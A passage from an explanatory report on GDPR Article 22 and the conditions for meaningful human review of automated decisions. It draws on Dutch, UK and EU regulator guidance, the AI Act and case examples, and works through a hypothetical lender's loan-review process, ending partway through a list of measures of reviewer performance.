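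She also argued that if an algorithm alone determines whether officials investigate someone, the choice to investigate is probably a solely automated decision. The authority would not dispute that the choice is automated. They disagree over whether being investigated affects a person significantly, and there is some judicial support for the view that it can. In 2020, a court in The Hague ruled on SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) reports that the court found that submitting a risk report on someone had a significant effect, though not a legal one. The court left open whether Article 22 applied. SyRI's reports also went into a register, so the case is closer to the stored risk labels that worried the authority than to an ordinary tax check.

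Two of Çapkurt's cases show how much depends on what officials do after the selection. In 2023, Amsterdam tested an algorithm that flagged 408 of 1,582 welfare applications for investigation. Staff worked through a six-question checklist before deciding whether to pass a flagged application to an enforcement specialist. Çapkurt concluded that Article 22 probably did not apply, because the staff could disagree with the algorithm. She could not reach a conclusion about the benefits office's model. Its scores had circulated widely, and nobody could reconstruct what most of them had led to. In one set of joint investigations, however, the score was the only reason for selecting 56 of the 561 addresses the office put forward.

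The government sided with the authority. In answers published in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen* (2025), two state secretaries wrote that selection falls outside Article 22 if officials use it only to consider whether to act, and if meaningful human involvement precedes any consequences. As far as they knew, public bodies used selection tools only in this way.

The Dutch data protection authority was less confident. Five weeks later, its *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) reported that the tax authority was using more than 100 selection tools, the oldest dating from the mid-1990s. By the tax authority's own account, nearly 15% of them involved no human. That does not prove a breach, because a tool without significant effects does not need human involvement. But the data protection authority asked for a plan, due by December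 2025, to test whether those tools met its conditions and whether the human involvement reported for the others was meaningful.

There is little evidence from other public bodies. Drouen and colleagues held group discussions with eleven organisations and got the impression that Article 22 did not apply to the tools they described. Many of the organisations believed that a file's selection had no influence on how an official then handled it. The experience of the benefits office is a reason to be cautious about that belief, and the researchers did not observe any officials at work. Some organisations were also still finding out which tools they had.

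### The UK regulator's draft definition

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, has proposed a definition of "decision" that is about as broad as the Dutch authority's. Its draft guidance from March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, describes a decision as a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis, that may "impact or influence actions taken" or engage a person's rights. A credit score would usually qualify, even if the lender did not rely on it heavily. How much the lender relied on it would affect whether the decision was significant.

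The draft excludes systems that only apply a rule that a human has set. If a business decides which payment cards to accept, software that rejects the other cards is not making a decision. By contrast, a lettings platform makes a decision when its software weighs someone's rental history, payment behaviour and landlord ratings and then blocks a lease. The line will be hard to draw in some cases. For example, the ICO lists fines and tax liabilities among decisions with legal effects, and software often sets those by fixed rules too.

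The draft is clearer on timing. It rules out involvement that comes too early or too late. Designing the system does not count, because that happens long before any individual case, and neither does typing in the data if the software then decides. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The manager's involvement is meaningful because the flag does not yet have the effect of a warning.

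Organisations may misjudge where their own decisions are made. The ICO found that many employers described recruitment software as decision support when it was in practice making the decisions about candidates, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

### Cases that never reach a person

Recruitment software often works in stages, and human involvement at one stage may not help applicants whom the software rejected at another. Reuben Binns and Michael Veale's *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021) analysed such processes two years before the SCHUFA ruling and identified five problems in applying Article 22 to them.

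With selective automation, software alone decides the cases of a particular group, even though the organisation may have adequate human involvement overall. An employer's recruiters may read most applications, for example, but no person was involved in the decisions about applicants whose forms nobody read. The ICO's draft likewise treats spot checks as insufficient because some decisions will not be checked.

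Early automation can also rule out later outcomes. Suppose software ranks 1,000 job applicants and a recruiter interviews only the top ten. The recruiter may choose carefully and freely among those ten, but the ranking has already decided the outcome for the other 990. Tools that sort visa applications raise a similar concern if the sorting limits what an officer will later consider.

Binns and Veale asked where the decision is made in a process with several steps, and warned that focusing on the final step can distract from the importance of earlier ones. SCHUFA partly answers their question by allowing an early score to count as a decision. But it gives no general method for finding the decisive step, and a process may have more than one.

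The remaining problem is whom Article 22 covers when a system could harm anyone who passes through it but actually harms only a few. It could cover everyone, because of what might have happened to them, or only the people who were harmed. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens favours the first reading. It considers whether this type of decision could significantly affect people, and a favourable result does not remove the protection. The ICO reaches a similar result in practice by advising organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they can confidently identify who will be significantly affected.

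The first reading is easier to apply, because an organisation has to know its duties before it knows the results. It also prevents a lender from classifying its process by its refusals alone.

### The lender, stage by stage

The Dutch argument about unselected tax returns would not help the hypothetical lender with its 700 automatic approvals, even if a private company could use its exception. The tax authority's profiling does not change the amount of tax, whereas the lender grants the loan because of the score. If the software also sets the interest rate, an approved applicant may pay hundreds of euros more because of a score that no employee has looked at.

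For the 300 proposed refusals, the software's referral of a file to the reviewer resembles selection for an ordinary tax check. It may delay the answer by a few hours, which is unlikely to be a significant effect. The reviewer makes the decision to refuse if they can approve the loan and really examine the file, but if they simply follow the score, the decision was made before the file reached them.

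Now suppose that on a busy day the software proposes 400 refusals. The reviewer can handle only 300, so the lender lets the software refuse the 100 applicants with the lowest scores. No human was involved in those 100 decisions, and the quality of the other reviews cannot make up for that, even though the lender can still say that a person reviews three-quarters of its refusals.

A label assigned by the software can also remain after a human reviews the decision. The reviewer might approve a loan that the software would have refused, but leave a "high risk" mark on the applicant's record, which the software then counts against their next application.

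To find such cases, the lender can ask what outcome each step determines, for whom, and whether a person can still change that outcome before it takes effect.

| Stage | What is fixed here? | For whom? | Can a later person still change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online form rejects applicants under 18 | Refusal, under a rule that managers set | Everyone under 18 | No |
| Software approves loans | The loan and its interest rate | 700 applicants | No, the loan takes effect first |
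| Software refuses the lowest scores on a busy day | Refusal | 100 applicants | Only if the applicant challenges it afterwards |
| Software proposes refusals to the reviewer | Nothing yet, if the review is genuine | 300 applicants | Yes, if the reviewer can approve the loan |
| Software stores a "high risk" mark | A disadvantage in future applications | Everyone it marks, including some who got a loan | Only if someone reviews the mark itself |

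## The reviewer's authority and competence

The hypothetical lender's 300 proposed refusals fall outside Article 22 only if the reviewer can change them. The Working Party requires the reviewer to have authority and competence but defines neither. Regulators in the Netherlands and the UK have since given more detail. An organisation can easily prevent a reviewer from using the authority it has formally granted. A competent reviewer also needs to know more than how the software works.

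### The Dutch tool and the UK draft

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, consulted on a draft of its tool for meaningful human intervention in March 2025. Its *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) lists public bodies, companies, trade associations, foundations and academics among the respondents. The final version came out on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). It consists mainly of questions and examples about people, technology and design, process, and governance. The draft placed competence under people, authority under process, and training under governance.

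The tool is not binding. In its press release for the final version, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens called it practical guidance meant to educate. But sixteen days after publication, the authority began using it in supervision, citing it in *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025 (2025-007107)* (2025), the annexes to a letter asking the Dutch tax authority for a plan. The annexes set out what officials must be able to do before their involvement counts. A Dutch controller would be taking a risk if it treated the tool as optional.

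The UK guidance is shorter on this subject and still a draft. Under the five criteria that the ICO published on 31 March 2026, a human reviewer should:

- examine the decision early enough for the review to make a real difference;
- be able to affect the result;
- have the "discretion and authority" to change it;
- know, through training and qualifications, how the system works, what its results mean, where it falls short and what harm it could do; and
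- weigh the information behind the decision.

The list is not exhaustive, and the reviewer should apply it to every decision. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The consultation on the ICO's new guidance closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026), and the final version had not been published by mid-November. The ICO will withdraw its older guidance once the new version is final, and plans to draw on it for a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

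The two documents share a source, the guidance on auditing AI that the ICO issued for consultation in 2020. The Dutch draft took part of its advice on training from that guidance.

### Permission to override and freedom to use it

In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how the EU's own institutions use personal data, recommends including a line in the reviewer's job description that gives them formal authority to override decisions. This helps because a reviewer who is unsure whether they may override a decision will probably not try, but it does not show that they can do so in practice.

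Sometimes a reviewer notices an error but can't correct it for a trivial reason. In an example from the Dutch draft, monitoring software alerts a manager that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees at once that the alert concerns the wrong person but has never learned how to change anything in the system.

More often, the reviewer knows how to override and has reasons not to. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories. Advisers had formal authority to override the result, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, citing research by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska, reports that they rarely did. A handbook told advisers that the system recorded every change, including corrections to data. One adviser from the pilot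 recalled that a trainer who had helped design the tool warned staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it" and they would have to explain themselves.

The Dutch authority attributes this to fear of punishment. Simmons & Simmons also mentions heavy workloads, poor training and unclear guidelines, so fear was probably not the only cause. The advisers kept their formal power throughout, but the handbook and the trainer made it risky to use, while they could accept the algorithm's category without risk.

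A duty to give reasons has the same effect if it applies only to disagreement. Suppose the lender's reviewer can confirm a refusal with one click but must write a paragraph to approve the loan. With hundreds of files waiting, the reviewer has a strong incentive to confirm. The reviewer may also find it hard to put a sound judgement into words. The Dutch draft describes an assessor who interviews a job applicant and concludes from experience that the person lacks leadership qualities, although software has scored them 9 based on their cover letter. The assessor may start to doubt this judgement because it is harder to explain than a score.

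The remedy is to ask assessors for their reasons when they accept an output as well as when they reject it. The Dutch draft expects them to be able to justify both. The ICO wants organisations to record how the human was involved in the decision, whatever the result. The EDPS recommends recording and analysing all overrides, which helps to find faults in the system, but an organisation that examines only overrides may repeat the Polish mistake. The Dutch authority warns that monitoring can make assessors less willing to question an algorithm, and advises organisations to take care over how they monitor and what they tell staff about it.

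Targets can remove a reviewer's freedom without dictating the decision in any single case. In another Dutch example, an intermediary that handles claims for insurers instructs its assessors not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. An assessor can still approve any particular claim, but not every claim that deserves it. Once assessors have reached this unofficial limit, they have no real power to help the remaining claimants. Speed targets instead limit how much the reviewer can read.

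A rule that a manager must approve each override goes further, because it takes away the formal power too and leaves the reviewer able only to request an override. Some organisations will have good reasons for a second opinion, and the EDPS recommends that more than one person independently check decisions with legal effects or a high impact. But it also recommends a formal procedure for settling disagreements "between a human and a high-confidence ADM system", if necessary by senior management. If disagreeing with the software is enough to start that procedure, the software's output stands until a manager rejects it. It would be safer to escalate cases based on what is at stake for the person.

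Punishment is the hardest of these problems to regulate, because organisations need to correct bad reviewers. The Dutch draft recommends not punishing assessors for mistakes they make when overriding the algorithm, but adds that incorrect decisions may still have consequences for them. The two statements are compatible if the organisation treats wrongly accepting the algorithm's output as strictly as wrongly overriding it, and responds to most errors with feedback or training. The EDPS similarly wants organisations to look for the underlying cause of a failure instead of a scapegoat, and to let operators halt the whole system without fear of reprisal.

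Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes much the same view from the ICO, that reviewers need authority to override and confidence that they "will not be penalised for so doing". The five criteria of 2026 do not mention penalties. This omission gives controllers only a weak argument that the UK test is limited to formal power, because the ICO asks for "discretion" and a reviewer who expects a reprimand for exercising discretion has little of it.

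The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, told the tax authority that an official must be able to go against the algorithm and must do so when necessary. If time pressure or a confusing system hinders this, the decision may still count as solely automated.

### Knowledge of the subject, the system and the rules

Even a reviewer with complete freedom to override needs to recognise when to do it. The Dutch draft divides this competence into the knowledge and skills needed to make the decision and a general understanding of the algorithm. It includes a good test of the first part, which is whether the assessor could make the decision without the algorithm, because someone who could not has no independent view to compare with the output.

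The ICO's criterion on training covers only knowledge of the system. On a literal reading, a data analyst who had never assessed a loan might satisfy it. The ICO presumably assumes that reviewers understand lending, since they must also weigh the relevant factors. It would do better to say so, because an employer could otherwise train its reviewers only in the software.

On the system itself, the ICO appears to ask for more. It expects reviewers to understand the logic, outputs, limitations and risks, whereas the Dutch authority's August letter asks for an understanding in outline of how the tool reaches its result and how the official's own assessment shapes the decision. The difference may be small in practice. The Dutch draft suggests checking whether assessors know:

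- which inputs matter most, and how the output changes when they change;
- which groups the system may flag more often;
- how often it makes mistakes; and
- when its output is likely to be wrong.

An assessor who could answer all of these would satisfy the ICO too.

The Dutch authority requires this knowledge because an assessor without it would have to redo the whole evaluation to know how much weight the output deserves. Çapkurt objects that Article 22 does not require the recipient of a score to know anything in particular, and the objection has some force. A loan officer who ignores the score and decides from the applicant's bank statements does not need to understand it, but the need grows with the weight the officer gives the score. On a related point, the ICO describes profiling as often too complex for reviewers to fully explain or challenge.

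Reviewers also have to know the rules they are applying, including the exceptions. Suppose the lender's policy allows loans to people who have been self-employed for only six months if they have a large deposit. A reviewer who understands credit and knows that the software undervalues irregular income will still confirm wrong refusals if nobody has mentioned the exception. The Dutch draft recommends teaching assessors where they can tailor a decision to the individual, and suggests that controllers write guidelines on when to correct the algorithm. These guidelines have to leave room for unexpected cases, because a reviewer who can override the algorithm only for listed reasons is still applying a fixed procedure.

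Competence also includes knowing when to agree. The Dutch draft discusses both automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output too readily, and "algorithmic aversion", the tendency to distrust an algorithm even when it is known to be more accurate than people. A reviewer who overrides good outputs on a hunch strongly influences the result but may do applicants considerable harm. The legal tests are better at identifying reviewers who have too little influence than those who use their influence badly.

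Some decisions need more knowledge than one person is likely to have. The Dutch draft gives medicine as an example and suggests a "team-in-the-loop", in which people who know the subject work with colleagues who can evaluate the algorithm. The ICO's criteria describe a single person, and it is unclear whether a team could meet them collectively. It probably could if the members discussed the case. If the doctor assumes that the analyst has checked the output, and the analyst assumes that the doctor will notice anything odd, nobody applies the team's knowledge to the decision.

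### Training and support

The requirement to train reviewers has some basis in case law as well as in guidance. The Dutch draft cites a 2023 ruling in which an Austrian administrative court held that a controller must train and instruct its reviewers so that they do not adopt an algorithm's results uncritically. A controller in the EU that fails to train its reviewers may therefore be breaching a legal duty as well as departing from good practice.

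The content of reviewers' training matters as much as whether it takes place. The Polish advisers' training taught them not to change the profiles. The Dutch draft recommends that trainers not present the algorithm as infallible or better than people, and not encourage assessors to adjust decisions to the organisation's interests, such as keeping customers. Trainers should explain how to reject an output and say explicitly that doing so will not have negative consequences.

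The EDPS concentrates on keeping reviewers competent over time. It recommends:

- compulsory training at the start, with exercises built on known failures;
- an up-to-date list of the skills each role requires;
- periodic tests in which reviewers decide cases without the system; and
- a fresh look at the oversight arrangements whenever the system changes.

The last point is easy to neglect. If the lender's supplier changes the score to give more weight to recent overdrafts, a reviewer who learned the old version may correct for a weakness that no longer exists. The tests without the system are needed because people who always see a recommendation can gradually lose the ability to decide without one.

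The EDPS offers its checklist for self-assessment, not as a test of compliance, so ticking every box does not prove that an institution's human involvement is meaningful. The EDPS also warns against using reviewers to compensate for a bad system. If a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly, it advises against using that system until it is fixed.

The Dutch draft treats support for reviewers as a possible sign of meaningful involvement, because they make serious decisions about people in a short time. It suggests giving them access to colleagues and a confidential adviser, and sharing decisions among several people. A reviewer who doubts a score can then discuss it with a colleague before deciding whether to act on the doubt. With no colleague to consult, the reviewer may feel safer confirming the score.

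Organisations that buy their software may be unable to give reviewers the necessary knowledge. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that some of them asked the Dutch authority whether they could impose requirements on outside developers. They can at least negotiate before they sign a contract. A controller that buys software the supplier refuses to explain accepts that its reviewers will not understand it.

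### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets similar requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many used for recruitment and credit scoring. Article 14 mainly concerns the companies that develop these systems, which must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

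A lender that complies with both articles will have done much of what the Dutch and UK regulators ask for. But its decisions may still be solely automated, because an overseer does not have to take part in each one. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) uses the common distinction between a human "in the loop", who is a necessary step in the decision, and a human "on the loop", who watches the system and can intervene. The paper argues that Article 14 requires a human on the loop, and that Article 22 of the GDPR is naturally read as requiring one in the loop.

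Suppose a well-trained employee watches the lender's 700 automatic approvals on a dashboard, understands the software and can stop it at any time. That employee may be an excellent overseer under the AI Act, but all 700 approvals are still solely automated because nobody considers the individual applications before the loans take effect.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* adds that good oversight of this kind may protect people better than a reviewer who rubber-stamps every file. That is plausible, since the overseer might notice a pattern of errors that no one would see in a single file. It is less persuasive as a criticism of Article 22, because the Working Party had already ruled out rubber-stamping. The stronger conclusion is that a controller may need both an overseer and someone who reviews individual files.

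The two laws also differ in scope. Article 22 can apply to simple automated rules that are not AI, and the AI Act's oversight duties can apply to systems whose outputs are not significant decisions about anyone. The EDPS notes that the AI Act and the data protection rules for EU institutions provide for human intervention "in different contexts".

Evidence prepared for one law can still help with the other, within limits. The AI Act separately requires organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI have sufficient "AI literacy". According to PPC Land's *Dutch authority publishes AI literacy implementation guide*, organisations should document their progress but need not measure each employee's knowledge. Such records would show that the lender ran a training programme, but not that the person who refused a particular loan understood the score.

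As adopted, the Act was to apply these duties to recruitment, credit scoring and similar uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them for those uses, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A controller should check the current amended text to see which date applies. Article 22 applies in the meantime.

### A junior reviewer and a senior one

Suppose the lender gives its 300 proposed refusals to a junior reviewer, who needs a supervisor's consent to depart from the score. The reviewer reads every file properly and knows what the score measures. One day they conclude that 12 applicants should get a loan, and the supervisor agrees to 3 of those loans.

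Whether a person decided those 12 files depends on how the supervisor handled them. If the supervisor read the bank statements and considered the junior's reasons, a person with authority made all 12 decisions, including the 9 refusals. If the supervisor refused the 9 because the branch had already made enough exceptions that day, the score in effect determined those outcomes.

The other 288 refusals are harder to classify. The junior examined them and agreed with the score, so extra authority would apparently have changed nothing. But the only person who opened those files could not have approved the loans. In the ICO's terms, the junior had some ability to influence the outcome but no authority to alter it. The consent rule may also have affected which files the junior raised, since someone who has lost nine arguments out of twelve will probably stop raising some borderline cases. Neither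 regulator has dealt with exactly this arrangement, but a lender that relied on it would be taking a legal risk. The lender could reduce that risk by letting the junior approve smaller loans alone and sending every larger one to the supervisor, whether or not the junior agrees with the score.

Now suppose a senior loan officer handles the files instead. The officer can approve any loan without asking permission but believes the score is a record of missed payments. It is actually a prediction, and it also falls when an applicant has little credit history. A woman who moved to the country last year applies with a good salary and healthy bank statements. The officer sees her low score, assumes she has missed payments elsewhere, and refuses the loan.

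Nobody restricted the officer, who reached the refusal independently but did so because of a misread score. The officer does not meet the ICO's criterion on understanding the system or the Dutch authority's requirement of an outline understanding. Çapkurt's approach gives the same result, because the score determined the refusal. That approach would give a different result for an applicant whose bank statements alone justified a refusal, since the officer would not have needed the score.

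The senior officer's problem is easier to fix than the junior's, because a short course could correct the misunderstanding, whereas the junior needs the lender to change who may approve loans. But if the score comes from an agency that keeps its method secret, as SCHUFA did, the lender may not know enough to teach the course. In that case, the lender could ask the officer to reach a provisional decision from the bank statements before seeing the score.

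## The reviewer's information and time

A loan officer can form a view from an applicant's bank statements only if the lender supplies them and allows time to read them. If the hypothetical lender trains its reviewer well and lets them approve any loan, but the screen shows only a name, a score of 480 and the cut-off of 500, the reviewer cannot form that view.

Two applicants who both score 480 look the same on that screen. The reviewer can only guess between them or treat them alike, which amounts to moving the cut-off. Suppose 30 of the day's 300 proposed refusals are wrong. A reviewer who approves 30 files at random will correct about 3 of the wrong refusals and grant about 27 loans that the lender should have refused. Approving the 30 applicants with scores closest to the cut-off might work slightly better, but a manager could get the same result without a reviewer by lowering the cut-off.

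The Working Party's guidelines require a reviewer to be able to influence the result and to consider "all the relevant data". A reviewer who sees only an applicant's score can't meet the second requirement, even if they can influence the result. To find the system's mistakes, they need information that distinguishes one applicant with a score of 480 from another.

### Inputs, missing facts and the person's own account

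The March 2025 draft of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' tool describes several algorithmic mistakes that a person would catch. In one, a misplaced comma makes an amount look exceptionally high, and the algorithm treats it as a sign of fraud. In another, an address field is empty because the person has a protected residential address, and the algorithm draws the wrong conclusion. In a third, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late on the day of a dentist appointment.

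A reviewer needs different information to catch each of these errors. Anyone who sees the amount can spot the comma. An empty address field looks the same whether the person forgot to fill it in or has a protected address, so the reviewer needs another record or permission to ask. The dentist appointment may be in a calendar that isn't connected to the clocking-in system.

Regulators differ on how far a reviewer must be able to look beyond the system's own data. The Dutch authority wants reviewers to be able to judge whether the algorithm's data are enough and to add factors they consider relevant. It warns that without that freedom, the decision could still count as solely automated. The ICO asks the reviewer to take into account the relevant data and factors "on which the decision was based". Read literally, that would let a reviewer look only at what the system used, although the ICO's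 criteria are not exhaustive.

The ICO expects more of a reviewer who reconsiders a decision afterwards. Under its *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), that reviewer should have access to the "original facts" the system used and consider any new evidence from the person. Original facts matter because systems often condense them. If the lender's software turns three months of transactions into a single figure for income stability, a reviewer who sees only the figure cannot tell that the gap in April was parental leave. It would make sense to give the earlier reviewer the same access.

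*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a post by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), gives the longest list of what reviewers must be able to know. It includes the person's data, how the organisation collected it, the data implicit in the model, the context the system ignored, and anything else the reviewer considers necessary in a given case. Nobody could fully know the data implicit in a complex model, so the list works better as a guide to where errors come from than as a standard for every review.

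More information is not always better for the person concerned. The Dutch authority points out that data minimisation still applies, that special rules protect sensitive data, and that a request for more information can be a burden. For example, an applicant who has to explain a drop in income may have to disclose an illness. The EDPS recommends that the reviewer's screen mask sensitive data the reviewer does not strictly need.

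For the same reason, reviewers need not contact everyone. The Dutch authority says contact may sometimes be necessary to understand an unusual entry or a gap. It also describes a civil servant who used to discuss a family's finances at their home and now has only an online form. It advises giving assessors room to tailor their approach when a situation is too complex for the form. At the lender, a reviewer who is not allowed to phone applicants has to guess what an unexplained payment was for.

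Reviewers may also concentrate on the information they can see and overlook what they do not know. PPC Land (2025) reports that respondents to the Dutch consultation raised this problem, known as "What-You-See-Is-All-There-Is". A lender could counter it by listing on the screen what it has not checked, such as whether the applicant has savings at another bank.

### Presentation and order

An algorithm may use hundreds or thousands of data points, far more than anyone can take in, so somebody has to choose what the reviewer sees. A poor choice can hide the errors the reviewer is supposed to find. Respondents to the Dutch consultation wanted organisations to explain why they chose the data and presentation they did.

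Reviewers also need context to interpret a score. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of a risk score of 0.5, which means little unless the reviewer knows what produced it and how it compares with other scores. At a lender, 0.5 might mean that half of similar applicants default or that the applicant ranks in the middle of all applicants, and those two meanings could justify opposite decisions.

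Colour can add a meaning the data do not support. A red score in a fraud system can imply that someone has committed fraud, so the authority prefers a more neutral display. It also warns that a system may offer only "yes" or "no" where an assessor would previously have found a tailored solution. For example, the lender's reviewer might want to offer a smaller loan, but the system might not include that option.

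The EDPS recommends showing a confidence score, which indicates how certain the system is of its result, with a plain-language summary of the reasons. The score can direct attention to doubtful cases, but it can also discourage reading, because a reviewer who sees "95% confident" beside a proposed refusal may think there is little left to check. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) acknowledges that explanations sometimes increase overreliance on a system.

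The order of information matters because people tend to hold on to what they see first, an effect known as anchoring. If a file opens with the label "potential fraudster", the assessor will probably read the rest with fraud in mind. Even alphabetical order can be unfair. The Dutch authority notes that sorting people by place could make someone from Amsterdam more likely to be investigated further than someone from Zoetermeer. This could happen if officials start at the top of the list and run out of time.

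One remedy is to show the system's output only after the reviewer has formed a view. To test whether assessors have enough room for their own judgement, the Dutch authority suggests having them decide several cases before the algorithm gives any input, then comparing the results. The EDPS wants auditors to consider whether reviewers should see the output only on request or after recording their decision. It notes that some radiologists who work with AI already make an initial judgement before seeing its output.

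Hiding the score would not be enough at the hypothetical lender, because only proposed refusals go to the reviewer, who therefore knows the system's answer before opening the file. The Dutch authority's advice on routine suggests a solution: add random cases that the algorithm did not select. If the lender held back 100 of its 700 approvals and mixed them into the queue, a quarter of the files would be ones the system would have approved, and the reviewer would have to read each file to tell which. The reviewer would have 100 more files to read, and 100 applicants would wait for loans they would otherwise have had at once.

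The authority also suggests that organisations keep assessors alert by building in control questions, or by replacing a general risk score with specific descriptions such as "risk of theft" and "risk of vandalism". It warns that presenting information differently may change the decision itself, so organisations have to make sure they still treat people equally.

### Review before the decision takes effect

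Even a well-informed reviewer has to act before the decision takes effect. A driver whose account is suspended loses income immediately, even if a later review reverses the suspension. In August 2026, the Dutch authority fined Uber 825 million euros in a case about the automatic deactivation of drivers' accounts, including suspensions for suspected fraud. Its deputy chair said that a human should have reviewed these decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber said it would appeal.

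Some decisions take effect too quickly for anyone to intervene. The AEPD gives the examples of boarding a flight, attending an event and entering a gym. If software turns a passenger away at the gate, a reviewer who opens the file an hour later cannot get them onto that flight.

Organisations may want to act provisionally in such cases and review the matter soon afterwards, but the provisional step can itself be a significant decision. The ICO gives the example of an automated freeze on a bank account because of possible fraud, which can affect the customer's finances immediately. Even if the freeze is temporary, it still lacks meaningful human involvement.

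Reviewing a finished result just before it takes effect is better, though the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens considers it weaker involvement than drawing a conclusion from the data. It contrasts an algorithm that labels a pupil a "slacker" with one that gives an assessor several data points to interpret. It accepts that thorough analysis of a finished result can still be meaningful. The lender uses this kind of review, so its case depends on how thorough the reviewer can be in the time available.

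### Time as a criterion

The AEPD makes time an explicit criterion, saying that a reviewer needs the necessary time for "each of the decisions" they are responsible for. In its example, someone who has to oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages every day would have to read and analyse about 21 pages a minute, which the AEPD considers generally unfeasible even without other duties.

The Dutch authority says that human involvement becomes less meaningful when reviewers have less time to decide, but that there is "no ideal time unit" because the right amount depends on context. Digital Policy Alert lists manageable workloads among the requirements of the final version. The binding texts only imply a time requirement.

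| Text | What it provides on time per case | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and the 2018 guidelines | Nothing explicit; reviewer should consider all relevant data | Binding article, non-binding guidelines |
| UK Act and ICO draft | Nothing explicit; reviewer should consider relevant data before the decision applies | Binding Act, draft guidance |
| California's definition | Nothing explicit; reviewer must analyse the output and other relevant information | Binding |
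| Dutch tool | Explicit: enough time, with questions about daily caseload | Guidance that the authority uses in supervision |
| AEPD post | Explicit: necessary time for each decision | Non-binding |
| EDPS checklist | Explicit: realistic timeframes and a maximum workload per shift | Self-assessment |

None of these texts sets a minimum review time per case, and there appears to be no general legal minimum. A single figure would make little sense because some judgments take longer than others. The EDPS compares checking that a photograph shows someone driving, which takes a moment, with judging whether the driver is breaking the law.

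The UK position could become firmer. Courts will have to take the ICO's planned code of practice on AI and automated decisions into account in relevant proceedings once it is final, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). If the code mentioned workload, a refused applicant could cite it directly. Under the present draft, the applicant would have to argue that the reviewer could not have considered the relevant data in the time available.

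### What happens to a slow reviewer

The average time per case is a poor measure of whether reviewers can spend longer on a case that needs it. The Dutch authority asks organisations whether assessors have to complete a minimum number of decisions a day, a requirement that makes careful reviewers look unproductive. The EDPS instead recommends a maximum, which gives reviewers a reason to stop before they start skimming. It also says that people should not have other tasks while they oversee a system, and recommends compulsory "cool-down" periods for those who make high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions.

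Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used software to pursue supposed welfare overpayments. Staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, partly because internal policies and performance targets prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy.

Suppose the lender's reviewer has finished only 200 of the 300 files by the end of the day. If the other 100 wait until morning, those applicants still get a review. If the system sends out the remaining refusals at midnight, those 100 decisions are solely automated. If the reviewer loses a bonus for falling behind, they will probably read less carefully the next day.

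### How long 300 refusals would take

The lender can estimate how long a review will take by listing what the reviewer has to read for one proposed refusal. The minutes below are illustrative, and a self-employed applicant's file could easily take twice as long.

| Task | What the reviewer might find | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Read the application form | A typing error in the income | 1 |
| Read the score, its main factors and the cut-off | The reason for the proposed refusal | 1 |
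| Read three months of bank statements | Regular income that the score undervalues | 4 |
| Check the credit report | A debt that belongs to someone else | 2 |
| Read payslips or accounts | A recent pay rise | 2 |
| Compare the case with the lending policy | An exception that applies | 1 |
| Decide and record the reasons | | 1 |
| Total | | 12 |

Twelve minutes is eight times the 90 seconds the reviewer has. In 90 seconds, they could read the application form and half of the information about the score, but would not reach the bank statements.

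Reviewing 300 files at 12 minutes each takes 60 hours, a full day's work for eight reviewers who each read for 7.5 hours without a break. If they spend six hours a day on files, which is more realistic, the lender needs ten reviewers. Phoning one applicant in ten for 15 minutes would add 7.5 hours and raise the number of reviewers needed to twelve.

Easy cases reduce the number of reviewers needed. If half the applicants clearly fail a single criterion and their files take only 3 minutes each, the total falls to 37.5 hours, or seven reviewers at six hours a day. Rushing through easy files, as the lender might say its lone reviewer already does, would not leave enough time for the hard ones. Even if 200 files took only 30 seconds each, the reviewer would have 3.5 minutes for each of the other 100, less than the estimate for the bank statements alone.

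The same reviewer could properly review the cases of applicants who ask. If the software refused all 300 applicants and 30 of them requested a review, the reviewer could spend 15 minutes on each, enough to read the file and anything the applicant had added. The UK generally allows this arrangement, but in the EU the lender would first need an exception.

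## Measuring whether the review is real

The hypothetical lender's reviewer has 90 seconds for a file that takes about 12 minutes to read. That is a good reason to doubt the reviews, but the lender could get more direct evidence by measuring how many of the system's mistakes the reviewer catches.

### Four measures of a reviewer's work

- The override rate is the share of the system's outputs that the reviewer changes.
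- The detection rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the reviewer changes.
- The wrongful-override rate is the share of the system's correct outputs that the reviewer changes.
- Time per case is how long the reviewer spends on a file before deciding.

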